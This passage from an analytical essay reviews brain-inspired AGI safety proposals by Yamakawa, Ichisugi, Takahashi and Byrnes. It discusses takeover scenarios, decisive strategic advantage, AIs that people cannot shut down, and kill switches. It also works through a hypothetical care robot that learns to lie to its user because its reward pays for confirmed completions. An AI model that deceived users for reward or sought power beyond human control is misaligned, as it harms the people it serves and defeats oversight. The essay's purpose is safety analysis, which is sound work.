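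The first rule is hard to reconcile with the goal of building AGI, since a machine that can learn any job has more ability than any one job requires. It also covers only robots for sale, so a laboratory's own system would come under only the second rule. Regulators could check who possesses a robot more easily than who possesses a program that copies itself, and Ichisugi did not explain how they would check for such programs. He did recognise, though, that a machine that thinks like a person could still be dangerous because of the ways it differs from one.

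### The argument from human-likeness

Yamakawa's first safety argument has four steps:

1. An AI modelled on the brain will think in a human way.
2. People will find it easier to communicate with such an AI and to give it human values.
3. An AI that people understand, and that shares their values, is less likely to harm them.
4. These advantages will last after the AI becomes more intelligent than people.

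He gave the example of an AI that looks after children, which would need to understand a child's feelings. He said this seemed equivalent to the "value alignment" that the Future of Life Institute and others discuss. But a confidence trickster may be very good at understanding people's feelings without caring about them. Easier communication therefore doesn't establish that the AI shares anyone's values. Such communication also isn't unique to brain-like systems, since people already talk to language models in ordinary language.

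An obvious difficulty with the third step is that humans deceive each other and seek power. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, includes a similar objection to copying human minds, which is that human nature may be a poor template because people are often not very nice. Yamakawa's defenders can answer that human motives only need to be safer than motives nobody has encountered before, that they may well be, and that people have long experience of spotting and restraining human wrongdoing.

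*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) makes a similar case for whole brain emulation. Eth argues that psychologists and psychiatrists could help screen an emulated person for antisocial tendencies, and that none of the billions of people with human-level intelligence has taken over the world. But he is describing copies of particular people. He doesn't extend this confidence to machines that borrow only some of the brain's features, which is the kind of machine the whole brain architecture approach would produce.

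### Bostrom's warning about partial copies

Bostrom called such machines neuromorphic AI. In The Conversation's September 2014 article *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, he described them as having elements "cribbed from biology" without being fully realistic. He preferred a mathematical approach, because working from first principles would force programmers to understand what they were building. He compared copying the brain to passing an exam by copying a classmate's answers. He wanted developers to be able to prove theorems about how a system would behave as it became more intelligent, but they could build a neuromorphic AI without understanding it well enough to do that.

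Bostrom also expected research on emulation to contribute to neuromorphic AI before anyone had copied a whole mind. He saw this as an unwelcome side effect, but WBAI is deliberately pursuing something very close to it.

Eth turns the warning into a curve of safety against similarity to the brain. More brain-like designs are messier and therefore harder to align with any chosen set of values. A design inherits human safeguards such as compassion only when it is very close to a real brain. Safety therefore falls and then rises steeply, and a partial copy could be worse than no copy or a nearly complete one. Eth drew the curve from these two arguments, not from measurements, so nobody knows where the lowest point is. Yamakawa's description of the brain as a "coarse reference" suggests that a WBA system would be nearer to the lowest point than to the safe end.

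The movement's best answer is that a BRA makes designers state each part's function, so they cannot copy blindly. This meets some of Bostrom's concern, but the programmers still need little neuroscience, and describing each part well does not prove how the whole system will behave. Today's leading systems also did not come from his preferred alternative. Their developers trained very large networks that they only partly understand, so his complaint about building without understanding applies to them too. Brain-like AGI may therefore compare reasonably well with its actual competitors, even if it compares badly with a mathematically proven design.

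### Copying how the brain learns without copying what it wants

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, has examined the first step of Yamakawa's argument in more detail than anyone else discussed here. He began a series of essays on brain-like AGI in 2022 and revised it in January 2026. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)* (2025), he discussed why brain-inspired methods might be the most plausible route to AGI.

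Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and much of the basal ganglia, acquires its contents during a person's life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives such as hunger, pain and those that underlie social feelings. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essayist who proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specific training signals into the brain calls this division a remarkable synthesis of the literature. Some neuroscientists disagree with the division, especially those who think evolution also built specialised knowledge into the cortex.

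In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 15. Conclusion*, Byrnes separates the question of how the brain's algorithm for learning from reward works from the question of what the reward is. Engineers could answer the first well enough to build a capable machine without answering the second. The machine would learn as people do, but its goals would be whatever its reward taught it. Ichisugi had in effect recommended this in 2014, arguing that engineers did not need to imitate human emotions and desires, which evolved to help living things reproduce, and should design useful ones instead.

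Byrnes describes two ways to make a brain-like AGI safe in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*. Developers of a "controlled AGI" decide what it should try to do and use the reward and other techniques to give it that goal. Developers of a "social-instinct AGI" work out the innate drives behind human kindness and morality and build them into the machine. They trust it because they know the process that formed its goals, even if they don't know exactly what those goals are. Byrnes wants researchers to pursue both paths. He is somewhat more optimistic that the social-instinct path is feasible, partly because a controlled AGI has no precedent in nature.

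Yamakawa's argument depends on something like the social-instinct path. His best reply to Byrnes is that a whole brain architecture should by definition include the hypothalamus and brainstem, so a finished one could contain the drives as well as the learning. That would answer the objection in principle, but the movement's published models mostly concern the hippocampus, cortex and basal ganglia. Its work on the amygdala is closer to emotion, but Byrnes places that region mainly in the learning subsystem, so modelling it would not supply the missing drives.

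Even a serious attempt to copy the drives would leave gaps. Byrnes suggests that researchers might realistically understand the 20% of the circuitry that produces 80% of human social behaviour. He thinks compassion for friends and pleasure in other people's misfortune come from separate circuits, so developers could also try to strengthen the first and weaken the second. He expects side effects, however, and other good and bad impulses may be impossible to separate.

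Byrnes says people could predict an AGI's behaviour by looking at humans if it were like a human in every respect, but he thinks no real AGI will be. Its developers would therefore need a detailed theory of how innate drives and experience combine to form moral intuitions, which he describes as a whole textbook that nobody has written. The lack of this theory is the most serious problem for Yamakawa's first argument, because being mostly like a human is only weak evidence of safety if nobody knows which of the remaining differences matter.

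### Whether a good upbringing would be enough

The founders also expected experience to make the AI more human. Yamakawa's laboratory at Dwango studied how children develop a basic understanding of the physical world, because he thought an AI would have to acquire knowledge as a child does to grow in the same way as a human. Ichisugi thought a robot that grew up in the same environment as people would learn common sense as they do, starting with simple facts, for example that objects make a noise when they collide.

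It is reasonable to expect a machine to learn common sense from experience, but experience alone may not make it kind. Byrnes points out that people have raised wolves and chimpanzees in loving homes, and that this has often ended in serious injuries. A child responds to affection because innate drives make affection matter to it. A machine without those drives could learn what its family wants and have no reason to care.

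Developers also can't control a machine's experience for long, because a brain-like AGI would continue learning after its release, just as adults change after they leave their parents' home. Byrnes therefore recommends assuming at first that the machine's drives and the real world matter more than its "childhood". He adds that childhood can still matter, since people from different cultures grow up with different ideas of a good life, and an AGI might take irreversible actions early or alter itself so that its first desires become permanent.

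Byrnes treats a 2017 paper by Jilk and colleagues, *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety*, as the more thoughtful version of the proposal. They would raise an AGI in a loving family only after installing human social instincts. Byrnes speculates that this kind of upbringing would probably work, although he is not convinced it is necessary. His disagreement with the movement's founders is thus mostly about whether the social instincts have to be installed first.

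### When the machine is faster than a person

The fourth step of the argument requires the AGI to stay human-like through changes that no human has been through. Byrnes gives the example of an AGI with ten times as many virtual neurons as could fit in a human brain. He doesn't know whether greater intelligence would change its motives. He sees no obvious connection between intelligence and goodness in people, and even if there were one, he would hesitate to extrapolate it far beyond the human range.

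Yamakawa told the Future of Life Institute that AI might go from the intelligence of one person to that of all humanity combined in only days or months, unless something such as a shortage of electricity slowed it down. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted that this would take 16 years. If it happened as fast as Yamakawa suggested, people would have very little time to benefit from the machine's similarity to them, or to find out whether its values were stable.

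An AGI can also be copied, so a harmful trait that would otherwise be confined to one person could appear in a million machines at once. Owners could alter the copies too, and Byrnes expects competition to encourage them to replace generous AGIs with selfish, ruthless ones, just as it would encourage them to loosen control over other kinds of AGI. Starting with a human-like AGI does little to prevent this, because the pressure comes from the people and organisations that use the machines.

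Developers could choose not to use these advantages by limiting a system's speed, size and number of copies, which would apply Ichisugi's idea of inherent safety to software. Human-likeness would then remain relevant for longer. But other developers would not have to adopt the same limits, and a slower machine may lose business to a faster one. The limits would therefore depend on enforceable regulation, as Ichisugi thought in 2014.

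### The argument from inspectable parts

In Yamakawa's 2017 interview, the fact that developers can break a WBA system into parts is an advantage for efficient development. He did not present it as a safety argument, but it suggests one:

1. Designers give each module a known function, based on a brain region.
2. The module still performs that function after training.
3. Developers who know what the modules do can find harmful goals or plans inside the system.
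4. They can find them early enough to correct them.

A BRA supports the first step directly. The second is less secure, because learning modules can drift from their intended functions. Yamakawa told the Future of Life Institute that understanding what deep networks learn had become an important technical hurdle, and many modules in a WBA system would be deep networks. An inspector could use the modules' labels to find where the system estimates the value of an action, but not to determine which actions it has learned to value.

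A harmful plan may also be spread across several modules. To deceive someone, a system has to remember what that person knows, predict what they will believe, choose its words and judge the result worthwhile. Different modules would share this work, and each might look normal when inspected alone. Yamakawa believes general intelligence depends on connections between features, and the more it does, the less inspectors can learn by studying the parts separately.

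Another problem is that a brain-like AGI would keep learning, so an inspection in January might be out of date by March. A company that stopped its AGI for repeated checks could fall behind one that didn't. Byrnes hopes interpretability and tests in closed environments will provide additional evidence of safety, but doubts they would be enough on their own.

Even a rough map of a system's components is useful. An inspector who knows which component calculates the reward error can record that signal and look for surprising rewards. Developers can disable a module and see which abilities disappear. To find out how much this helps, researchers could hide the same harmful goal in a WBA system and in an ordinary network of equal ability, then give separate teams the same time to find it. If the team inspecting the WBA system consistently did better, inspectability would be a safety advantage of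 the approach that did not depend on the AI having human values.

### The argument from openness

Yamakawa's other stated reason was that shared development would stop one group from owning AGI:

1. A group that alone controls AGI can keep its benefits and use its power over everyone else.
2. The brain gives researchers a common plan, so many of them can contribute to one platform.
3. One group will find it hard to take possession of a system that many people built openly.
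4. Sharing the technology removes more danger than it creates.

The second step is plausible, since researchers with rival theories can share the brain as a reference. The third does not follow as easily, because a company could train an open design privately on its own data and hardware. The most capable working system would then belong to that company, even though the design remained open to everyone.

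Yamakawa did not state the fourth step, and he supplied the means to question it. He suggested estimating humanity's "half-life" from the number of decision-makers who could destroy it. In a simple version, each of *N* people independently has a small probability *p* of doing so in any one year. The time until humanity's chance of survival falls to one half is then roughly:

half-life = 0.693 ÷ (*N* × *p*)

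Yamakawa mentioned a model in which 10 million people have the power to destroy humanity. If, for illustration, each has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of using it, humanity's half-life is about 69 years. If open publication gives the same power to 100 million people, the half-life falls to about 7 years, and defenders would have to stop nine out of ten attempts to bring it back to 69. Yamakawa noted that attempts to prevent disaster would complicate the calculation, and he was unsure how valuable the result would be. He also said the risk would rise further if advanced AIs became decision-makers themselves. In this model, every independent AI with the power to destroy humanity would add to *N*, the number of actors with that power.

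Secrecy reduces *N* but makes the first step more worrying. In a review of *Superintelligence*, the AGI developer Ben Goertzel (2015) described Bostrom as wanting heavy regulation of advanced AI, and perhaps its restriction to a small set of government-approved researchers. Fewer people could then cause a catastrophe, but fewer outsiders could notice the group's mistakes or resist it if it abused its power.

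Defenders of openness can respond that publication helps people who find faults and build defences, as well as attackers. Publication could also be selective, with WBAI releasing its brain maps, specifications and safety tests while regulators limit who can run a complete, highly capable system. This would combine Yamakawa's shared platform with Ichisugi's control of possession, but it would depart from WBAI's policy of publishing its technology in full.

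Yamakawa considered openness compatible with control. He expected international bodies, governments and companies to develop standards for advanced AI, and at a 2017 forum in Tokyo he mentioned a network kill switch as a way to limit AI that runs on the internet. A kill switch is useful when someone controls the machines the AI runs on, but it offers much less protection once anyone can download the whole system and run it privately.

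### A human-like learner with an engineer's reward

Suppose a care robot has faithful models of the brain's cortex and basal ganglia, but an engineer has written its reward. Ichisugi suggested something close to this, that an artificial brain should feel pleasure when it performs its expected task well. The robot receives 1 point whenever its user confirms that it has finished a job.

One day the robot can either attempt a difficult job, with a 70% chance of success, or falsely tell the user that the job is done. The user would believe the lie 90% of the time. Honest work has an expected reward of 0.7 and lying has an expected reward of 0.9, so the robot learns to lie. A person who valued the user's approval in the same way might also feel guilt worth -0.5. That would reduce the expected reward of lying to 0.4, so the person would do the work.

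The engineer could add a penalty for lies that the user detects. Since the user catches only one lie in ten, the penalty would have to exceed 2 points to make honest work the better choice. If the robot got better at lying and the user caught only one in twenty, the penalty would have to exceed 5. People, by contrast, can feel guilty even when nobody catches them. An accurate model of the basal ganglia would only help the robot learn more efficiently from the reward it had, without giving it a sense of guilt.

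The robot might still do well on WBAI's fidelity tests. Its layout could match the brain's wiring, its error signal could behave like dopamine, and its users would report that it performs very well. Testers would notice the missing social drives only if the BRA included those drives and they looked for their effects.

Yamakawa's claim about values fails in this case. His claim about communication partly holds, because a robot that grew up among people might use familiar concepts and explain itself clearly. But it would have no built-in reason to be truthful, and if it lied, its understanding of people would make the lies more convincing.

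Inspection would be more useful. A reviewer could read the engineer's reward rule and notice that it gives reward when the user confirms the job is finished, whether or not it is. The reviewer might also see that the value component scored one option 0.9 and another 0.7. But to recognise the first option as a lie, the reviewer would have to interpret categories that the cortex model had learned for itself.

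Open publication would let outsiders both find the faulty reward and replace it. Modelling the cortex and basal ganglia might take thousands of researchers many years, but a malicious user could write a new reward in an afternoon. Ichisugi's rules would still apply to this robot, because their limits on ability and possession do not depend on its reward.

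## The prediction of an ecosystem of interdependent AIs

Koichi Takahashi asked whether one machine could ever overpower all the others, whereas the argument about human-like AI concerns whether people could trust one powerful machine. He presented his answer in Japanese at the June 2018 conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence and revised it for the society's journal that November. The English translation, *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023), describes four possible futures and six constraints that would decide between them. On his account, a single AI can dominate only if it overcomes or avoids all six constraints, so his analysis leans towards a world of many AIs, although he did not set out to predict which future will happen.

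### What Takahashi assumes

He starts from four assumptions:

1. People will develop any technology that the laws of physics allow, if they invest enough resources.
2. Someone will develop those technologies that repay a rational investment, although some have to wait for others, as the telephone had to wait for the microphone.
3. Technology spreads at a constant rate, so rivals share each invention after a certain time.
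4. Temporary imbalances of power between competitors even out, although a chance event can sometimes fix an outcome for good.

The last two assumptions favour a world of many AIs even before any constraint is added. If rivals soon share every invention and power evens out, a leader will lose its lead unless it is unusually lucky. Takahashi adopts these assumptions to keep the analysis simple and offers no evidence for them. A company that keeps its methods secret, or buys most of the available computing power, could considerably slow the spread of inventions and power.

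### Four possible futures

In the singleton scenario, an AI improves itself repeatedly until it has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others. In the multipolar scenario, an AI could technically do this, but treaties, politics or the AIs' dealings with one another prevent it. A singleton could still emerge later, for instance after a shift in power or an act of terrorism.

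In the ecosystem scenario, technical limits prevent any AI from gaining a decisive advantage, so many autonomous AIs coexist and come to depend on one another. People could not shut this network down because they would depend on it too much, just as they depend on the internet and the power grid today. If the AIs or the links between them were complex enough, nobody could predict how the whole network would behave. Takahashi called this the "Ecological scenario" in the English abstract of the 2018 conference paper, *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*.

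In the upper-bound scenario, AI designed by humans never gets beyond a sub-human level and cannot operate without human instructions.

The AIs in an ecosystem could be below, at or above human level. If they were all superintelligent, Takahashi thinks the scenario would differ from the multipolar one only in whether one of them could still gain a decisive advantage. People might therefore live among AIs far more capable than they are, with no practical way to turn them off. The ecosystem scenario is about the balance of power between AIs, and people could do well or badly in it.

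The difference between these futures depends partly on what counts as a decisive advantage. Bostrom defined it as a technological or other lead sufficient for "complete world domination". *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) describes a sequence in which people build an AI that can improve its own hardware or software, a series of more intelligent AIs follows, and one or more superintelligences gain a decisive advantage and use it to cause a catastrophe such as human extinction.

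Takahashi's definition of a singleton is stricter than Bostrom's, since it requires an AI to have an effective answer to every possible move by its opponents. An army can conquer a country without having an answer to every form of resistance. A singleton is less likely under the stricter definition, but this is partly a matter of wording. Preventing domination would also not prevent every catastrophe. In Yamakawa's comparison with a small room full of bombs, anyone could kill everybody without first dominating the others.

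### Where the ecosystem idea came from

Takahashi credits a 2017 work by Yamakawa for his description of the ecosystem, but the reference list of the English translation has no 2017 work by Yamakawa. The only paper by him in the list is from 2019 and concerns the conditions for peace among AIs. The closest match from 2017 is the Future of Life Institute interview, in which Yamakawa described his "ecosystem of shared intelligent agents". He dated the idea to July 2015, three years before Takahashi's conference paper.

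The two researchers differ on who would be in charge. In Yamakawa's version, a superintelligence watches over the whole society, while people steer the ecosystem and ensure that everyone shares in its wealth. Takahashi's ecosystem has no such guardian. He also presents it as something that could follow from technical limits and economic incentives, whether or not anyone wants it, which makes his idea easier to test than Yamakawa's and less comforting.

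### Autonomy and self-redesign

Whether the world leaves the upper-bound scenario depends on the constraint on autonomy. Takahashi links autonomy to versatility, the ability to cope with exceptions and changing surroundings. He argues that a system performing the same computation as the brain's connections would have the same cognitive abilities, so a machine as versatile as a person is physically possible. This argument holds only if the mind is entirely physical. He leaves open how much such a machine would cost to design, and how much of human versatility comes from having a body or from learning.

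If engineers overcome this constraint, Takahashi expects economic incentives to produce an ecosystem of interdependent AIs. He measures the usefulness of an automated machine by how long it can act without human directions, so he expects owners to pay for more autonomy as long as the cost is reasonable. Autonomous AI would then spread to almost every part of society, where AIs would start to rely on people and on each other. Takahashi's *Levels of Autonomy in Science Automation* later applied the same reasoning to AI that does scientific research and proposed a scale of autonomy from 0 to 6.

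The constraint on self-redesign concerns whether an AI can design an AI faster or more capable than itself without using more computing power. Takahashi treats this mostly as an engineering problem about modules. If a system has six modules with ten possible designs each, there are a million combinations to try, but only sixty designs if the modules are independent enough to improve one at a time. If the constraint holds, no AI can get far ahead of the others by redesigning itself, which favours the ecosystem; otherwise, a singleton becomes more likely. Self-redesign also offers a second way out of the upper-bound scenario, since people might build a machine that is below human level but able to improve itself.

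Yamakawa's engineering method depends on the same property. An AI built from his well-documented modules could itself use the documentation, so a whole brain architecture might be unusually good at redesigning itself. Takahashi does not draw this conclusion, and he notes that nobody has tested whether a human-level system can have such separable parts, or whether the brain's wiring is that separable.

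### AI that does AI research

Yamakawa thought a leap in intelligence was possible within days or months, which depends on the second constraint failing badly. AI systems already do some of the work of AI research, such as writing code, but the share they do is a poor measure of how fast the research is going.

If AI does 80% of a project almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, the project takes a fifth as long as before. If AI does 95%, it takes a twentieth as long. In practice the gain is smaller, because AI takes time too, people have to check its results, and experiments have to wait for computing power. A laboratory could therefore report that AI writes most of its code even though its research advances only slightly faster than before.

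A project can also speed up without becoming self-sustaining. To sustain itself, each improvement in AI has to make the next one enough easier to find to offset the easy improvements being used up first. If each round of research produced 80% of the gain of the round before, the total would never exceed five times the first gain. If each round produced 120%, the gains would keep growing until something else ran out. To show that the constraint is failing, researchers would need to find growing gains over several generations of AI, with computing power and staff held constant. They cannot tell which pattern holds from figures for how much code AI writes.

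*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) argues that a true explosion in economic growth could happen only after AI had taken over, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold back progress. If the same is true of AI research, an AI would have to take control before it could benefit from runaway improvement. This would support Takahashi, since many singleton stories need the improvement to come first. However, it would support him only while people keep making the decisions, and a company that removes them from the process would gain an advantage over one that does not.

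### How much energy thinking requires

Takahashi's third constraint comes from thermodynamics. When a computer erases one bit of information, it has to release a minimum amount of heat. Physicists call this minimum the Landauer limit:

minimum energy per erased bit = *k* × *T* × ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which links temperature to energy, *T* is the temperature above absolute zero, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, the limit is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Takahashi estimates that a modern computer uses about 10⁻¹⁷ joules for one switch and describes this as about 10,000 times the limit, but the ratio of the two figures is about 3,500.

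Takahashi estimates that a single arithmetic operation on numbers with *N* bits of precision erases between *N* and *N* × log *N* bits. With *N* = 10 and logarithms to base 2, that is 10 to 33 bits, or 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ to 9.5 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. His figure of about 10⁻¹⁸ joules is at least ten times too high.

He then compares this with the brain, which he estimates does 10¹⁶ calculations per second on 10 watts:

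10 joules per second ÷ 10¹⁶ calculations per second = 10⁻¹⁵ joules per calculation

| Comparison | From Takahashi's rounded figures | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Energy of one switch ÷ Landauer limit | about 10,000 | about 3,500 |
| Minimum energy of one 10-bit operation | about 10⁻¹⁸ joules | 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ to 9.5 × 10⁻²⁰ joules |
| Brain's energy per calculation ÷ that minimum | about 1,000 | about 10,000 to 35,000 |

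The corrected figures strengthen Takahashi's conclusion that physics does not rule out an affordable device that computes as much as a brain. They weaken his other conclusion, that conventional computers would need a large amount of energy to go far beyond human performance. A one-gigawatt power station could run the equivalent of 100 million brains at the brain's own efficiency, or about a trillion at the higher of the two recomputed minimums. All these numbers depend on his rough estimate for the brain and on the assumption that one brain calculation is comparable to one computer operation.

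Real machines have been much less efficient. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) estimates that the 2016 version of AlphaGo used more than 164,000 watts, over 8,000 times the 20 watts used by a human player. Wu multiplied the number of chips by a typical power for each. The result is a poor guide to current systems, because AlphaGo is a ten-year-old program that only played the board game Go, but it illustrates how a shortage of electricity could slow an AI long before it got near the Landauer limit.

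The thermodynamic constraint therefore favours the ecosystem only weakly. Takahashi also notes that the limit does not apply to computation that loses no information, such as some quantum computing, but it is uncertain when useful machines of this kind will exist.

### Experiments and distance

To keep improving without using more resources, an AI would eventually need better hardware, which would require learning how new materials and devices behave. Takahashi argues that the AI could speed up this research only so far. A physical experiment takes as long as the process it studies. A simulation can be faster if it combines well-understood effects in a new way, but when the basic properties of a material are unknown, the computer has to calculate in finer detail than the process itself and usually takes longer than the process would. The AI also has to test many explanations when it does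 not know which one is right.

This fourth constraint favours the ecosystem because it gives rivals time to catch up. Takahashi mentions only in passing that an AI can still improve on its existing hardware if its software uses that hardware inefficiently. He does not estimate how large this gain could be. If it is a thousandfold, an AI could get far ahead before it had to wait for a single experiment.

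The last of the six constraints is locality. No signal can travel faster than light, so an AI that is spread out has to wait for signals from its distant parts. A signal needs about 67 milliseconds to travel halfway around the Earth, and twice that for the round trip. Takahashi puts the human brain's response time at about 100 milliseconds. An AI that consulted computers on the other side of the world before each decision would therefore react no faster than a person. An AI in a single 30-metre hall could send a signal across it in a ten-millionth of a second.

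A large AI could instead station copies of itself around the world and let them act independently. The copies would have to keep their information consistent, and Takahashi points to two results from computer science that limit this. Under Brewer's CAP theorem, if the network between two copies breaks, each must either wait or continue with information that may be out of date. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson showed in 1985 that a single failed process can prevent a group of computers from reaching agreement within any fixed time. Takahashi accepts that engineers can usually get around both problems by waiting for repairs, but an AI that has to wait cannot guarantee a fast response.

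Locality favours the ecosystem because small, nearby AIs would keep a speed advantage in their own area. Takahashi also uses locality to argue against the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge's idea that a computer network might one day "wake up" as a superintelligence. He thinks such a mind would be too slow to control events in the real world. Locality protects people much less than it protects other AIs, because governments and companies can take days to decide, and an AI's delay of a tenth of a second would not help them.

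### Why a modest lead may not be enough

The fifth constraint on Takahashi's list, relative advantage, is the centre of his case against a singleton. He considers AIs that control roughly similar amounts of matter and energy and have incomplete information about each other. He argues that such an AI gains an advantage by predicting its rivals' actions faster than they can predict its own. To stay ahead, it must predict further into the future than its rivals' reaction time plus any communication delay.

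Looking further ahead gets expensive, because each possible action leads to several possible replies. If every further step of foresight costs ten times the computation, then:

extra steps = log₁₀(how many times more computing power the leader has)

An AI with a thousand times the computing power of its rival can see only three steps further ahead, and one with twice the computing power gains less than a third of a step. Takahashi infers that being somewhat more intelligent is not enough to block every attack, and that the leading AI would need an advantage of many orders of magnitude. It would also have to predict disturbances from the environment, which may be harder than predicting its rivals.

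This follows if the computation needed to look ahead grows exponentially with the number of steps. Takahashi writes more loosely that many problems need "polynomial or exponential computation" and that the benefit is therefore generally logarithmic, which is wrong for polynomial problems. If the computation grows with the square of the number of steps, an AI with a thousand times its rival's computing power can see about 32 times as far, or 320 steps when its rival sees ten. In the exponential case, the benefit depends on the base. A thousandfold advantage adds about ten steps if each step doubles the computation, but only three if each step multiplies it by ten. Nobody has measured which kind of problem AIs would face in a struggle for power, and they would probably face both.

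Wu reaches a similar conclusion without this mathematics. Wu thinks a leading AI's rivals only have to block it, which usually takes less time than becoming able to take over the world themselves. Wu's example is the atomic bomb. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938 and the United States tested a bomb in 1945, but even then it did not rule the world. This example supports Takahashi less than it appears to, because the United States may have held back partly by choice, and Wu accepts Bostrom's argument that whatever holds human organisations back from seizing power may not restrain an AI.

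### Leads that become permanent

Takahashi allows one exception, in which an AI might get an almost decisive lead by luck and make it permanent before its rivals catch up. He calls this a "frozen accident", a term from debates about the origin of life, where an early chance event can determine what follows.

The outcome depends on whether an AI can use a new method to take control of most of the world's computing power before its rivals copy the method. If copying takes twelve months, an AI that needs only nine will win. Takahashi does not estimate either period, so readers cannot tell from his paper how rare these accidents would be. Even if the chance were only 1% a year, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one in fifty years, so an ecosystem could last for decades and still end in a singleton.

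He describes two ways an AI could turn a lead into domination. It could expand outwards by taking over most of the available computers, which would require overcoming the constraints on relative advantage and locality. Or it could expand inwards by repeatedly rebuilding its own hardware, so that its initial advantage grew exponentially. He considers the first route very demanding and leaves open the conditions under which the second could begin.

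Takahashi expects autonomous AIs to acquire resources that help them predict, which is a form of instrumental convergence, since better predictions are useful for almost any goal. He suggests that whether a singleton or a multipolar scenario emerges may depend on whether designers can limit this tendency. Where physics leaves a singleton possible, the outcome would therefore depend on alignment.

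### Whether domination requires foresight

The argument from foresight fits a long game between well-informed players, but an attacker breaking into a rival's computer system may need only one unpatched weakness. If the system has 1,000 parts and each has a 0.1% chance of an exploitable flaw, there is a 63% chance of at least one. An attacker who finds it may be able to disable the rival in one move, without having to predict the next thirteen.

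This advantage of attackers makes a stable singleton easier to achieve in some ways, but it also makes one harder, because a dominant AI would have thousands of parts to defend and a much weaker opponent might find one it had missed. Under Takahashi's definition, such an AI would not have a decisive advantage. An ecosystem in which attack is easier than defence could therefore continue without a permanent winner and still be extremely violent. Yamakawa later looked for ways AIs could restrain one another.

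Physical limits are also a weak guarantee against domination, which may require far less capability than they allow. Wu mentions the European conquests, in which better ships and guns were enough to defeat peoples in the Americas, Africa, Asia and Australia. The Europeans were not more intelligent, and their technology was nowhere near the limits of physics. They also never became a singleton, because they kept competing and fighting with one another, but this did little to help the peoples they conquered.

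The same could happen in an ecosystem of AIs. Takahashi's constraint on relative advantage applies when no side controls vastly more matter and energy than another. It might describe relations between leading AIs quite well, but humans could end up with far fewer resources and much slower reactions. His argument that no AI could dominate the others therefore does not rule out AIs together dominating people.

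### What remains of the upper-bound scenario

The upper bound has the least support of the four futures in Takahashi's own paper. He assumes that people will build anything physics allows if they invest enough, and he argues that physics allows a machine with human abilities. The scenario can then come true only if the machine costs too much. That was a reasonable possibility in 2018, but it is harder to defend now that language models do many kinds of intellectual work and AI programs can write and test software without a person directing each step.

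His definition combines a limit on intelligence with a limit on autonomy, but one could hold without the other. An AI might exceed people at mathematics and programming and still need supervision when something unexpected happens, especially in the physical world. A limit on autonomy is therefore more plausible today than a limit on intelligence. Developers might find that the last few per cent of reliability costs more than it earns, and keep people in charge of the difficult cases. Takahashi's scale from 0 to 6 suits this possibility better than his 2018 scenarios, because different fields could stop at different levels.

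Even a firm limit on AIs' capabilities would not guarantee that people could turn them off. Takahashi gives the internet and the power grid as examples of systems that nobody can practically shut down. Neither is intelligent, but people depend on them too much to switch them off. People could come to depend on a network of limited, closely supervised AIs in the same way.

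## Using a society of AIs to keep the peace

If people can't switch off a network of AIs, the AIs will have to keep order among themselves. Yamakawa examined how they might do this in *Peacekeeping Conditions for an Artificial Intelligence Society*, a 2019 paper reprinted in the collection *Artificial Superintelligence*. He also hoped the AIs could settle human disputes, since institutions such as the United Nations have not ended war.

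A year earlier, Yamakawa (2018) had already argued in *Fundamental consideration on future society with speed tolerances* that social rules have to adapt faster as technology speeds up, so people should let AI decide some of them, within limits. He called the design of the AI's value function, the formula it uses to score possible decisions, critically important.

### Three conditions for peace

In the 2019 paper, Yamakawa lists what an AI system would need in order to keep the peace among people:

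1. The system runs continuously and stably.
2. It has a way to intervene in human societies that keeps the peace on the basis of a common value.
3. All of human society can agree on at least a minimum common value.

He tries to establish only the first condition, using a thought experiment. He suggests the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals as a candidate for the common value. He mentions that AIs could arbitrate, persuade and educate, but he doesn't work out how they would intervene. Even if his argument succeeds, it shows only that AIs could live peacefully with each other.

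### Why agents with the same mission come into conflict

Yamakawa imagines a group of intelligent agents that people have sent to another planet to make it habitable. He chose this setting to simplify the structure of human conflict and to reduce the influence of readers' personal histories. All the agents have the same final goal. They work separately because each has to react quickly to its surroundings, and because an accident could destroy any one machine.

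An agent cannot act directly on a goal as broad as making a planet habitable, so it breaks the goal into smaller ones that suit its body, job and location. Yamakawa calls these the agent's local values. The agent would finish nothing if it kept changing them, so it comes to protect them, along with the hardware it needs to achieve them. This is an example of instrumental convergence, and it occurs even though the agent's final goal is harmless.

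The agents could avoid conflict if each believed that all the others had socially acceptable goals. Yamakawa defines these as goals that contribute to the common goal and don't in practice conflict with any other agent's local values. He describes three obstacles:

- **Communication.** Links between agents sometimes fail, which leaves them with the same choice as Takahashi's distant copies, to wait or to risk acting on old information.
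- **Comprehension.** Agents differ in their bodies, knowledge and abilities, so they may interpret the same goal differently.
- **Computation.** Each agent has to check its own goals against everyone else's, and then change them or ask another agent to change.

The computation grows quickly with the number of agents. If every agent has five goals and the group compares them all, two agents at a time, ten agents need 1,125 comparisons and a thousand need about 12.5 million.

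Agents can save effort by working with others that resemble them, since agents with similar designs and circumstances probably have similar goals. Yamakawa expects this to produce uniform groups that cooperate well internally but compete with each other for resources. These groups may then put effort into attack and defence that should have gone into the mission.

He also assumes that every agent acts in good faith and never pretends, lies or betrays another. The conflicts in his thought experiment therefore come from scarcity and misunderstanding. He doesn't show that a society of AIs would remain stable if some of them were deceitful.

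### Managing goals

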